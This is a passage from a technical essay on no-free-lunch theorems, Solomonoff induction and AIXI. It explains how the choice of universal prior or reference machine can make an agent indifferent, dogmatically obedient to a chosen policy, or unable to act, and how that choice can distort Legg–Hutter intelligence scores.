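Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Wolpert thought Schurz was recommending equal weights on frequencies, like the second weighting of the oatmeal histories, and objected that statistical physics successfully uses equal weights on individual arrangements. Schurz replied that he had never recommended any particular prior. He added that people who do favour equal weights on frequencies mean them as degrees of belief, which experiments on physical chances cannot refute.

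The guarantee for meta-induction does not carry over directly to agents. A forecaster who follows the wrong method still sees the day's outcome and can work out how every other method would have done. A player who takes one box in Newcomb's problem learns what one-boxing earned. Even if she looks in both boxes, she can't tell what a two-boxer would have found, because the predictor filled them for a one-boxer.

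## Does giving simple environments more weight restore a ranking?

Procedures can differ in average performance when some environments have more weight than others. For example, a prize is in one of three boxes, with probability ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C. A searcher who opens the boxes in the order A, B, C needs 1.75 tries on average, and one who opens them in the order C, B, A needs 2.25. If the boxes were equally likely, both would need 2. If C had probability ½ and A and B had ¼ each, their averages would be swapped.

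A non-uniform prior can therefore produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on the prior. Advocates of weights based on program length hope to avoid this dependence by favouring structure in general rather than any particular kind. Their weights do break the tie, but the advantage is slight in search and large in sequence prediction, and its size depends on the reference machine.

### Classification

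*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that classification algorithms do not all perform equally well when simpler labellings get more weight. Each string of n bits has a label, 0 or 1, and the learner knows all but k of the labels. The prior is a version of Solomonoff's, which gives more weight to labellings that short programs can produce. Under this prior, for any fixed k and large enough n, some algorithm gets fewer than half of the unseen labels wrong on average.

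The proof relies on few properties of the prior. If all the known labels are 1, the algorithm guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it always answers 0 or always answers 1, whichever has the lower expected error. The error rates of those two answers sum to 1, so the better one is wrong at most half the time. The labelling that is 1 everywhere has a short program, so its weight stays above some fixed δ however large n becomes. With k unknown items, 2^k − 1 other labellings match it on the known items and differ somewhere on the unknown ones. The proof assumes that their weights shrink toward zero as n grows, because a program for such a labelling must usually specify where the exceptions are.

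This guarantees a gain of only about half of δ. If δ were 0.01, the algorithm would get about 49.5 per cent of the unseen labels wrong instead of 50. The paper calls the proposition "extremely weak".

A more useful result in the same paper bounds the error of a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with what it has seen. If it sees a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of n items, and the true labelling has complexity K, its error rate on the other items is at most about 2K/(θn), ignoring some constants. With a million items, a tenth of them used for training, and a labelling of 500 bits, the bound is about 1 per cent.

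The random choice of training items matters. Suppose the items are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and each item's label is its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight items beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get all the others wrong. If coin tosses decide which items it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. This example depends somewhat on the reference machine, since with so few items a different machine could make a different labelling the simplest. According to the paper, such effects should disappear for natural machines once there are more than about a thousand items.

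### Search

Igel and Toussaint (2004) proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on every measure if and only if any two functions that take the same values equally often have the same weight. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) show in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that weights based on program length violate this condition.

Their proof uses needle functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. All needle functions on N points take the same values equally often, so a tie would require them to have equal weights. However large N is, a short program can describe the needle function that is 1 at the first point. But there are N needle functions and at most N/2 programs of log₂N − 1 bits or fewer, so at least one needle function needs a longer program. When N is large enough, the weights must therefore differ. Everitt and colleagues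 also prove that the tie breaks for one measure of performance, the number of evaluations an algorithm needs to find the maximum.

The gain is limited, though, because every computable search algorithm a has a counterpart to the anti-predictor: a function that is nearly as simple as a and on which a finds the maximum last. A program can find such a function by simulating a on every possible function. The program needs to contain only the code of a and a fixed routine for finding the worst case, so its output is at most a constant number of bits more complex than a, no matter how many points there are. The worst function therefore keeps a fixed share of the simplicity prior as the number of points N grows. Since a needs all N evaluations on that function, its average number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to N.

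The fixed share may be tiny. It is about 2^−100 for an algorithm with a 100-bit description, so this bound has little practical use. Needle functions give a similar limit that applies even to incomputable algorithms. If the needle is equally likely to be at any point, every algorithm needs (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average, and the universal prior gives each needle function at least a constant fraction of its weight under that uniform distribution. Many functions are simple to describe but hard to search, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can beat random search only by a constant factor. However, their constants allow large differences between algorithms.

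### Is simplicity a fact about the world?

These results assume a prior that favours simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that actual problems justify this prior. They begin with a no-free-lunch theorem based on compression. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also be used to store them in fewer bits, but random labels almost never compress. At most about one string in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. So on random labels, a classifier can save hardly more bits in total than its own program contains. With a million random yes-or-no labels and a 10,000-bit classifier, the saving is at most about 0.01 bits per label.

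Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of several real image and tabular datasets, and could reject with great confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data such as airline delays into images and gave them to vision networks. The networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones, even though the tables had no spatial structure. This is good evidence that the problems people have collected are far from a uniform sample, and that one learner can do well on many of them.

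Past success with simple hypotheses is weaker evidence about the next problem, as a theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems and eventually sees the complete solution to each. The counting argument from the oatmeal example applies to whole problems as well as single days, so if all series count equally, experience with earlier problems does not help with later ones. The paper compares this to natural selection. If creatures with every possible rule of behaviour are equally common at the start, those that survive the first three days are no more likely than others to survive the fourth. Past success therefore supports simple hypotheses only for someone whose prior already allows learning from one problem to the next.

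The paper also points out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always devise a code that gives short names to whatever the prior favours. It proposes favouring programs that are short for someone who can consult all the information already available. An ideal predictor of this kind can do worse than a rival by at most a constant plus the further information about the data contained in the rival's code. Two people with different information would still weight environments differently.

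### A guarantee for predicting sequences

Prediction of sequences has a much stronger result, which doesn't require averaging over environments. The task is to give probabilities for each bit of a sequence after seeing the bits before it. Call μ a source if it generates bits without reacting to the predictions. The probability that the universal mixture ξ gives to a sequence x is a sum of terms 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x). None of them is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

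ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), for every source μ in the class and every finite sequence x.

Mathematicians call this property dominance. To turn it into a bound on errors, charge a predictor −log₂ p whenever it gave probability p to the bit that actually occurred. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit, and a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their costs add, and the total cost of ξ on a sequence x is −log₂ ξ(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

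−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The total loss of the mixture ξ therefore never exceeds that of μ by more than K(μ) bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents this bound as an optimality result because it holds on every sequence, including those μ did not generate. If μ is a rival forecaster with a 50-bit program, then after a million predictions the total loss of ξ is at most 50 bits higher. Like the guarantee for meta-induction, this bound compares the predictor with each rival separately, so the no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict it.

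If μ generates one definite sequence, it gives that sequence probability 1 and has zero log loss, so the total log loss of ξ is at most K(μ) bits. Suppose we always guess the bit to which ξ gives the higher probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of ½ or less, so ξ loses at least 1 bit. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most K(μ), however long the sequence continues. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar bound for random sources. The expected sum of the squared differences between the probabilities given by ξ and by μ, over all steps, is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. This sum is finite, so with probability 1 the predictions of ξ converge to the true ones.

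The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n ones in a row, ξ assigns a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. Both probabilities are very small, but the bound doesn't guarantee that someone who makes only a few predictions will avoid the errors.

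### What a new reference machine changes

By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c, set by the length of the programs they need to simulate each other, such that

|K_U(ν) − K_U′(ν)| ≤ c, for every ν in the class.

Replacing U with U′ changes the bound on the excess loss from K_U(μ) to K_U′(μ), which is at most K_U(μ) + c. Suppose a source that always produces the same sequence has a complexity of 300 bits on U, and c is 1,000. The bound on the number of wrong guesses then rises from 300 to at most 1,300. This increase does not depend on the sequence's length, so the share of wrong guesses still falls toward zero. After 1.3 million predictions, it is at most 0.1 per cent under U′.

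This protection depends on whether one chooses the machines or the sequence first. If one fixes two machines, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as sequences get longer. But if one fixes a sequence and then chooses the machines, as Sterkenburg points out, the difference between its complexities on the two machines "can be literally anything", and so can the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give it.

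For example, let x be the record of a million coin tosses, with a complexity of about a million bits on U. Define U′ as a machine that prints x when its program is the single bit 0, and that runs any program for U preceded by a 1. This machine is universal, and it adds at most one bit to the complexity of any other object. But the complexity of x falls to one bit, so its weight rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to ½. The invariance theorem still holds, with a c of about a million, because U can't simulate U′ without a copy of x.

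The same trick works on the two versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the ordinary version N and its mirror image N′ both take 20 bits on U. A universal machine that reserves the program 0 for N, and puts a 1 in front of every other program, gives N a weight of ½ and N′ a weight of 2^(−21). If we consider only these two environments, N has a probability of about 0.999999, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Another universal machine reserves 0 for N′ instead, which makes two-boxing better by a similar margin.

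*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a result that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any chosen finite length. For example, one can take a universal mixture and, for each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, multiply the probability of every sequence that begins with that string by some positive factor, keeping the total at or below 1. The smallest of these factors is still positive, so the new mixture dominates every source that the old one did, with a different constant. By choosing the factors, one can make the first ten predictions almost arbitrary.

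With enough data from a computable source, any two universal predictors converge to the true probabilities and so to each other. However, Sterkenburg notes that for each pair there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

### When the mixture is only approximate

No computer can calculate ξ exactly, so any usable predictor is an approximation. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how well the guarantees survive. They measure the approximation error η as the expected extra cost, in bits, of using the approximate predictor on sequences drawn from ξ. Suppose that someone fits a predictor to the mixture for U and then tests it on sources with the weights of U′, where complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits. The average total squared error exceeds that of the exact mixture for U′ by at most an amount of the order of

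c + 4^c · η.

The factor 4^c arises because the raw weights 2^(−K) can differ by a factor of 2^c, and scaling them to add up to 1 can introduce another factor of 2^c. For machines 10 bits apart, 4^c is 1,048,576. An approximation error of a thousandth of a bit then adds about 1,000 to the bound, ignoring constant factors, while the term c adds only 10. If the mixture is exact, η is zero and only c remains, so the bound grows exponentially with c only when the mixture is approximate.

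This is an upper limit, and actual losses may be much smaller. But Li and Teng prove that a similar penalty, about η · 2^(K(μ)), occurs for infinitely many individual sources μ. A predictor can be very bad after an opening string to which ξ assigns extremely low probability, and this hardly increases η. The predictor will then always do badly on a source that always begins with that string. But when the test uses the same weights as the mixture for U, the average excess error is at most η ln 2. A predictor can therefore do well on average under one prior and still do terribly in environments to which that prior gives little weight.

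### Belot's results without any prior

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that there is still no winner if we avoid choosing weights and compare methods only by which tasks each can master. He considers five models of learning from an infinite sequence of bits. In the simplest, a learner is a rule that guesses the next bit from the bits so far, and it succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

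Every such learner has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess. On any sequence where one eventually stops making mistakes, the other eventually makes only mistakes. Neither is therefore better than the other in its range of success, and choosing between them requires some view about which sequences to expect.

Other pairs of learners do have a ranking. Given any learner m and any list of sequences, Belot builds a learner that succeeds on every sequence m does and on every sequence in the list. It starts by following m, and after each mistake it switches between m and a rule that guesses according to the first sequence on the list that fits the data. On any sequence that m masters or that is on the list, at least one of the two eventually stops making mistakes, so the new learner makes only finitely many. Every learner fails on some sequences, so putting one of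 those on the list always gives a better learner, and no learner is best.

Each learner also succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many possible sequences. Once it has stopped making mistakes, the bits so far and its own rule determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite string gives at most one sequence on which the learner succeeds.

In a more lenient model, the learner may keep making mistakes as long as their share of all its guesses tends to zero. It then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these form a topologically meagre set. One can picture this as a game where two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a string, and the second player wants the learner to fail. On each turn, she adds bits that contradict the learner's guesses until at least half of all its guesses so far are wrong, so the share of mistakes never tends to zero, whatever the first player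 does. Belot proves similar results for learners that give probabilities instead of guesses, and for computable learners on computable sequences.

A meagre set can have a high probability. The sequences where half the bits are ones in the long run form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Success can therefore be rare in Belot's sense and still be likely under a suitable prior.

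The universal mixture ξ is no exception to his results. A learner that always guesses the more probable bit under ξ masters every computable sequence, but its rule is not computable, so it doesn't qualify in the models that require computable learners. In the models that allow any rule, another learner can master all the same sequences and one more that it misses.

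## How can a universal prior make a bad policy optimal?

A strange prior causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the predictor sees the next bit of the sequence whatever it guessed. Such a prior can harm an agent more, because the agent's actions can do irreversible damage and also determine what evidence it gets.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter described the simplest case in 2003, with two environments that each offer the actions 0 and 1. Only the first action matters. In one environment, starting with 0 leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and starting with 1 leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that knows its environment collects a total reward of m over m steps. An agent that doesn't know collects nothing in one of the two environments, whichever action it picks first. Choosing the first action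 by coin toss gives an average total of m/2 in both, so the expected loss still grows in proportion to m.

Hell is a trap, a low-reward part of an environment that the agent can never leave once it enters. The agent learns immediately that it chose wrongly, but it can't use this knowledge to escape. By contrast, someone predicting a sequence that is either all zeros or all ones starts out just as ignorant but makes at most one mistake.

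Hutter had considered whether some policy might do nearly as well in every environment as the best policy for that environment, with a shortfall that becomes negligible compared with m. The pair shows that no policy can. He thought it unfair to penalize an agent m rewards for one uninformed choice, and suggested counting the choice as a single wrong decision. He claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would then tend to zero in every relevant environment, though he allowed that some strange environments might be exceptions. Above all, he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn or solve problems significantly faster.

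Agents can also do much worse than predictors when there is no trap. In another of Hutter's examples, one of N actions always earns a reward and the others never do. Each failure rules out only the action tried, so for any order of trying there is an environment where the right action comes last, after N − 1 failures. If it takes 20 bits to specify the right action, N is about a million, and the agent can fail about a million times. A predictor learns the right bit even when it guesses wrong, and it makes at most about 20 mistakes on a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits.

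### What an agent learns about its own policy

The universal mixture does help an agent to predict, but only along the path it takes. Write V(π, ν | h) for the value of continuing with policy π in environment ν after history h, rescaled so that it again lies between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any policy π and any environment μ in the class, as the agent follows π in μ and the history h grows,

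V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0, with probability 1.

This follows from the dominance property that protects predictors, applied to the agent's percept sequence with its actions taken as given. The estimates of future percepts under π therefore become accurate, which makes the estimate of future reward accurate too.

The theorem applies to any policy, including AIXI's, so AIXI eventually estimates correctly what its own policy will earn. But that policy may still be bad, because another policy may earn far more in μ. If ξ assigns that other policy too low a value, AIXI has no reason to try it and never discovers the error. Similarly, a diner who orders the soup every day knows exactly how good it is, but if she wrongly believes the fish is poisonous, she never tries it and never learns that it is safe.

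Hutter saw this difficulty in 2003. He noted that ξ converges to the true environment for the actions the agent takes, but that a proof of optimality would also need convergence for the actions it does not take. He could show this for some restricted kinds of environment, but acknowledged that his result did not apply to some relevant ones.

### Building a mixture to order

Everything now depends on what a universal prior may say about untried actions, and the definition allows it to say almost anything. Leike and Hutter use a simple lemma to exploit this. Take any universal mixture ξ whose weights a program can approximate from below, and any environment ρ in the class, and combine them:

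ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ, where q and q′ are fractions, q is above 0 and q + q′ is at most 1.

Every environment keeps at least q times its old weight, which is still positive, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. A universal mixture can therefore put 99.9 per cent of its weight on any one environment and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent over all environments in proportion to their old weights.

Such a change adds only about ten bits to the bound on a predictor's total loss. But if it favours an environment in which experiments are disastrous, an agent may never gather the evidence that would correct that environment's weight.

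### The indifference prior

The first of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning that its discount function gives no weight to anything after step m. When there are two actions, 0 and 1, the construction changes the reference machine U into a machine U′ that reads the first m bits of every program as a mask. At step k, U′ passes the agent's action to the rest of the program unchanged if the k-th bit of the mask is 0, and passes the opposite action if it is 1. The rest of the program runs as it would on U.

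A mask of m zeros changes nothing, so U′ can do whatever U can and is universal. Now let ξ′ be the mixture that comes from feeding U′ random bits. Each of the 2^m masks has the same probability. For any fixed sequence of m actions, running through all the masks turns it into every possible sequence of m actions exactly once. Hence

ξ′(percepts given actions) = 2^(−m) · Σ ξ(percepts given s), summed over every sequence s of m actions.

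The agent's actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so under ξ′ nothing the agent does in its lifetime affects its observations or rewards. Every policy therefore has the same value and is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Learning does not help, because each step has its own bit of the mask. For example, a program might always reward action 1 and never action 0. If the agent tries 1 and gets the reward, it can infer that, for this program, the first bit of the mask was 0. The second bit is an independent coin toss, so at the next step both actions are equally likely to earn a reward. The result is a tie like Hibbard's, but under a prior that still gives positive weight to every environment in the class.

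With a lifetime of one step, the mask has a single bit, and half the programs receive the agent's choice reversed. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the ordinary version the same weight as a version in which one-boxing pays $1,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000,000, so both choices have an expected payoff of $500,500.

The proof extends to more than two actions if we number them around a circle and let the mask shift the agent's choice by some number of places. Its main limitation is that the machine has to be chosen for a particular lifetime. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the extra actions have no mask and the theorem no longer applies. Leike and Hutter call U′ unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. They add that such a machine also weakens the guarantee for prediction, because a bound of K(x) mistakes doesn't limit errors in the first m predictions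 if every program is longer than m bits. A predictor can still recover after those m predictions, but the agent can't because its lifetime is over.

### The dogmatic prior

The indifference prior leaves AIXI with no preference, whereas the dogmatic prior makes it strongly prefer whatever policy the prior's designer chose. Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε a small positive number. Define an environment ν as follows.

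- As long as every action so far is the one π prescribes, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the first action that departs from π, ν returns a reward of 0 at every step, forever.

Since π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below, ν belongs to the class. By the lemma, the following is therefore a universal mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The weights ½ and ε/2 need not add up to 1, because only their ratio affects decisions. With ε = 0.01, ν starts with 100 times the weight of ξ.

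Suppose that the agent has obeyed π so far and that its history is h. To update the share of belief in ν, we multiply each weight by the probability that the corresponding environment gave to h. Under obedience the two probabilities are equal, ν(h) = ξ(h), so they cancel:

share of ν = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

This is the share ν had at the beginning, and no observation can change it while the agent obeys. This holds because ν copies the whole mixture ξ. If ν copied a particular world instead, a surprising observation could lower its share.

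Now compare the two options open to the agent. If it continues with π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so the value is V(π, ξ | h), as it would be with no threat at all. If it departs, ν gives nothing from then on, and the most it can hope for from ξ is a value of 1. Departing is therefore worth at most

(1/(1 + ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. So whenever V(π, ξ | h) is greater than ε, obeying is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that a departure would be punished forever, departing is worth at most 0.0099, and the agent obeys whenever obeying is worth more than 0.01.

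Suppose there are two levers, one giving a reward of 0.2 per pull and the other giving 1, and π always pulls the first. AIXI soon estimates the value of π correctly, at about 0.2. If this estimate never drops to 0.01 or below, AIXI never pulls the better lever. A single pull of that lever would eliminate ν, because ν assigns probability 0 to any reward after a departure from π. The agent would then continue with the unrigged mixture ξ.

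In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter describes an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid" because its prior makes it expect hell if it prints anything else. If it kept getting zero reward, the agent might eventually risk printing something else, but with a small enough ε even an occasional reward could be enough to prevent this. Another commenter compares the agent to people who believe that the sun will not rise unless they sacrifice someone. As long as they make the sacrifice every day, they see the same sunrises as they would if the belief were false.

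Some participants doubted that the agent was being stupid, since an agent that is nearly certain an experiment leads to hell is right not to perform it. This is true, and the proof relies on AIXI choosing correctly given its prior. The post's defender replied that the fault lay in the prior, which someone had constructed to make hell unnaturally probable. But that prior still meets the definition of universality, which was the only condition the theory of AIXI had placed on it.

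Leike's thesis proves the theorem again with a separate threat for each environment. Every environment gets a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives no reward once the agent deviates. The new prior is a mixture εξ + (1 − ε)ρ, where ρ gives each partner the weight that ξ gave the original. With ε = 0.01, the partner has at least 99 times the weight of an original that carries no threat. While the agent follows π, evidence can change the weight of such a pair as a whole but not the odds within it. The agent may therefore learn every law of its environment and still be 99 per cent sure that deviating from π would end all reward. Hibbard's pairs, by contrast, had equal weights and so favoured no action.

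This second version does not require ξ to be an environment in the class, so it also covers Bayesian agents that consider a smaller class of environments, provided that class includes the partners. It fails if the class contains only environments where the agent can always return to any state and the agent looks further and further ahead over time. No punishment in the class then lasts forever, and Leike and Hutter cite a result that a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally whatever its initial weights.

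### How much reward a dogma needs

A dogmatic prior can even make an agent predict badly when its rewards depend on its predictions. Leike and Hutter imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each mistake. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, well above a small ε, so AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third of the bits right, while a predictor that tosses a coin gets half.

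AIXI gives the wrong answer in this task because it expects endless punishment for giving the right one, not because it is ignorant of the sequence. If the sequence is computable, AIXI comes to predict its own rewards accurately, including the zeros. There are only two possible answers, so when AIXI expects one to be wrong, it in effect knows that the other is right.

The exception is an agent that at every step cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter describe it as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", and it does succeed at sequence prediction. It ignores later punishment, and even immediate punishment deters it little when π is about to give a wrong answer, because obeying π would also earn nothing. Once the agent is confident enough that π's answer is wrong, even a 1 per cent chance that no threat exists makes the other answer better. When it gives that answer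 and receives a reward, it stops believing that departing from π leads to hell.

An agent does not have to be very far-sighted for the prior to make it obey π. Suppose the discount is γᵗ and π's next correct answer is two steps away. The value of obeying is then (1 − γ)γ²/(1 − γ³). At γ = 0.5 this is 1/7, about 0.14, so with ε = 0.01 the agent obeys. At γ = 0.1 it is about 0.009, slightly below the 0.0099 that departing can be worth, so an agent that is sure of the sequence departs.

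The same analysis applies to a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the ordinary predictor fills the boxes again each round. Suppose the dogma is always to take both boxes. Every round then pays $1,000, or about 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. Along this history, the value of two-boxing under ξ is always positive and tends to about 0.001, so it stays above some fixed positive number. If ε is smaller than that number, AIXI takes both boxes forever and never receives the $1,000,000.

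No universal prior can keep an agent one-boxing forever against the anti-predictor. One-boxing earns nothing there, and an agent that persisted in it would come to expect nothing from it. But every universal prior gives some weight to the environment in which two-boxing earns the maximum reward each round, and a history of unrewarded one-boxing never lowers that weight. The expected reward from two-boxing therefore stays above some fixed positive level, and AIXI eventually tries it. The two cases differ because of the $1,000 in the transparent box.

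### Imitating any computable policy

The dogmatic prior works only while obedience seems worth more than ε. For an agent that discounts the future, this is hardly a restriction, because ε can be as small as one likes and the distant future counts for little. Leike and Hutter infer that AIXI can be made to imitate any computable policy. More exactly, for every computable policy π and every ε above 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ whose AIXI satisfies

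|V(AIXI, μ) − V(π, μ)| < ε, for every environment μ.

This holds even for environments that no program can describe.

To prove this, let k be a number of steps large enough that rewards after step k carry less than a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, 90 steps are enough. There are finitely many histories of at most k steps, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them, because the class includes an environment that would produce that history and then give reward 1 forever. Let ε′ be a positive number smaller than all of these values. Under the dogmatic prior for π built with ε′ in place of ε, AIXI does exactly what π does for the first k steps. It may do anything after that, but the remaining rewards can change its value by less than ε.

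The number ε′ may have to be very small. Even with only two possible percepts, there are about 10²⁷ series of 90 percepts, and ε′ has to be smaller than the lowest value π has after any of them. The resulting prior would be extremely lopsided, although still universal by definition.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, the match can be exact, and π need not be computable, because only finitely many decisions matter and a program can store them in a table. For every policy there is then a universal mixture under which its actions are the only optimal ones throughout the agent's life, whereas the indifference prior made all policies tie. An agent that does nothing can be an AIXI, and so can one that always does the opposite of what another AIXI would do. The Legg–Hutter score uses the same mixtures, so the choice of mixture can also give any policy the highest score.

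### The Gödel prior

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also designed a bounded version called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each of them for at most t steps per decision. With every action, a program must output a lower bound on the value it will achieve. Because a program could output an inflated bound, AIXItl accepts a program only if it can find a proof of length at most n that the program's bounds never exceed its true value in ξ. At each step, AIXItl takes the action of the accepted program with the highest bound. Hutter argued that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

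Leike's thesis describes a reference machine on which AIXItl accepts no programs. Let q be a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. The new machine U′ begins step k by running q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a bound of 2, regardless of which program it was given. Otherwise it does what the original machine U would do.

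If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, and U′ behaves exactly like U. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that q never halts, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed. It can prove that if q ever halted, every program would output a bound of 2, which would be too high because no value exceeds 1. A proof that some program's bounds are always correct would therefore prove that q never halts, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. So no such proof exists for any program. However large t, l and n are, AIXItl's list of accepted programs stays empty, so it has no action to take.

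The result applies to any formal system that cannot prove its own consistency. Despite the name "Gödel prior", this failure differs from the other two, because U and U′ behave identically and each environment has the same weight under both. AIXI would therefore act as it did before. Only AIXItl is affected, because it depends on what a formal system can prove about the machine. Leike regards this as a reason to approximate AIXI more directly, with an algorithm whose answer improves the longer it runs. That would avoid the search for proofs, but not the problems caused by the indifference and dogmatic priors.

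### Priors that nobody has rigged

The indifference prior is built to fit a chosen lifetime, and the dogmatic prior to fit a chosen policy. The proofs show that such priors exist and are universal, so universality alone does not ensure good behaviour. They do not show that a reference machine chosen for some other reason would produce such a prior, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that their machines should count as unnatural. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would, with probability 1, come to act optimally in any computable environment, and gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how the conjecture can fail.

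Several people in the LessWrong discussion suspected that the problem would not arise in practice. One suggested that an ordinary programming language such as C++, with nothing odd added, should be safe as a reference machine. Another agreed that the problem would probably require a language designed to cause it. Both acknowledged they had no proof.

A proof would have to deal with the fact that every universal prior includes, for each computable policy, an environment that punishes departures from it. For a policy as simple as "always choose 0", the program for that environment need not be long. Programs of similar length produce environments where departing leads to heaven, and an agent that follows the policy gets no evidence against either kind. Whether AIXI experiments depends on the ratio of their weights. As with Newcomb's problem and its mirror image, program lengths determine that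 ratio only up to a constant factor. The odds of 100 to 1 in the example with ε = 0.01 correspond to a difference of less than seven bits in program length.

One participant in the discussion proposed a training period instead of a search for the correct prior. During training, an operator would override the agent's controls and force it to try things. If a forced departure from the agent's policy earned a reward, it would immediately disprove the dogmatic prior's prediction that such departures are punished. Another participant objected that a prior might put great weight on a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training period could safely test that, so a bad prior can make an agent reckless as well as timid. The proposer conceded that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long to correct, and that some universal priors must therefore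 be better than others.

A milder failure can occur even when nobody rigs the prior. According to Leike, Laurent Orseau proved that under every universal prior there are computable environments in which AIXI eventually stops exploring and misses a later chance to do much better. Someone who rigs the prior can decide in advance which policy AIXI will follow, and can prevent it from exploring even once.

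## What does a change of reference machine do to intelligence scores?

The reference machine sets the weights in the Legg–Hutter score, so changing it can raise or lower a policy's score even if the policy behaves exactly as before. Hibbard proved in 2008 that almost the whole score can come to depend on one environment. For any computable environment μ and any small number ε, there is a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies

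V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

The environment μ has a weight of ½ on this machine, and all other environments together have less than ε.

### A machine that tests one environment

The construction starts with any universal machine U₀ and a number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε (for ε = 0.001, n = 10 is enough). The new machine treats programs as follows.

| Program | What the machine does | Share of random bit strings that begin this way |
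|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes μ | 1/2 |
| Between one and ten 0s, then a 1 | Runs forever without output | 1/2 − 1/2,048 |
| Eleven 0s, then any program p for U₀ | Runs p as U₀ would | 1/2,048 |

The machine is universal because it can run every program for U₀ when eleven bits are added to the program. Those bits divide the weight of every environment except μ by 2,048. The weights on U₀ added up to at most 1, so the other environments now have at most 1/2,048 between them. Most of the remaining weight goes to programs that never produce anything. Hibbard notes that these programs could compute μ instead. This would not change the score, which counts only the shortest program for each environment.

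On this machine, an agent that beats another by 0.002 or more in μ always has the higher score. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter expected to score very low, would score near the top if μ were chess. If μ is the ordinary Newcomb problem N, one-boxing scores about 0.4995 and two-boxing about 0.0005. If μ is the mirror image N′, one-boxing scores almost nothing and two-boxing about 0.5.

Other agents can also outscore the original machine's AIXI on a new machine built for the purpose. From a finite table of that AIXI's possible actions in its first n steps, one can construct an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at each of those steps and some other agent a reward of 1. If most of the discount weight falls within those steps, the other agent scores higher on a new machine that favours this environment. The new machine's own AIXI still scores highest there.

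Because the weights have a finite total, a finite number of environments determines all but ε of any agent's score, even if the reference machine wasn't chosen to bias the scores. Hibbard also questioned whether the simplest environments should count most. A predictor looks for programs that explain its data, and shorter explanations are better, but in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer programs pose harder ones. Still, the weights must eventually shrink toward zero, because infinitely many environments share a finite total.

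His solution was to use a finite set of environments, written as programs in an ordinary programming language and neither very short nor very long, with numbers for actions and observations. Short programs that combine arithmetic with conditions tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, so an agent could learn from these similarities. He deliberately biased the test toward environments like the physical world.

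### Low scores for AIXI, high scores for doing nothing

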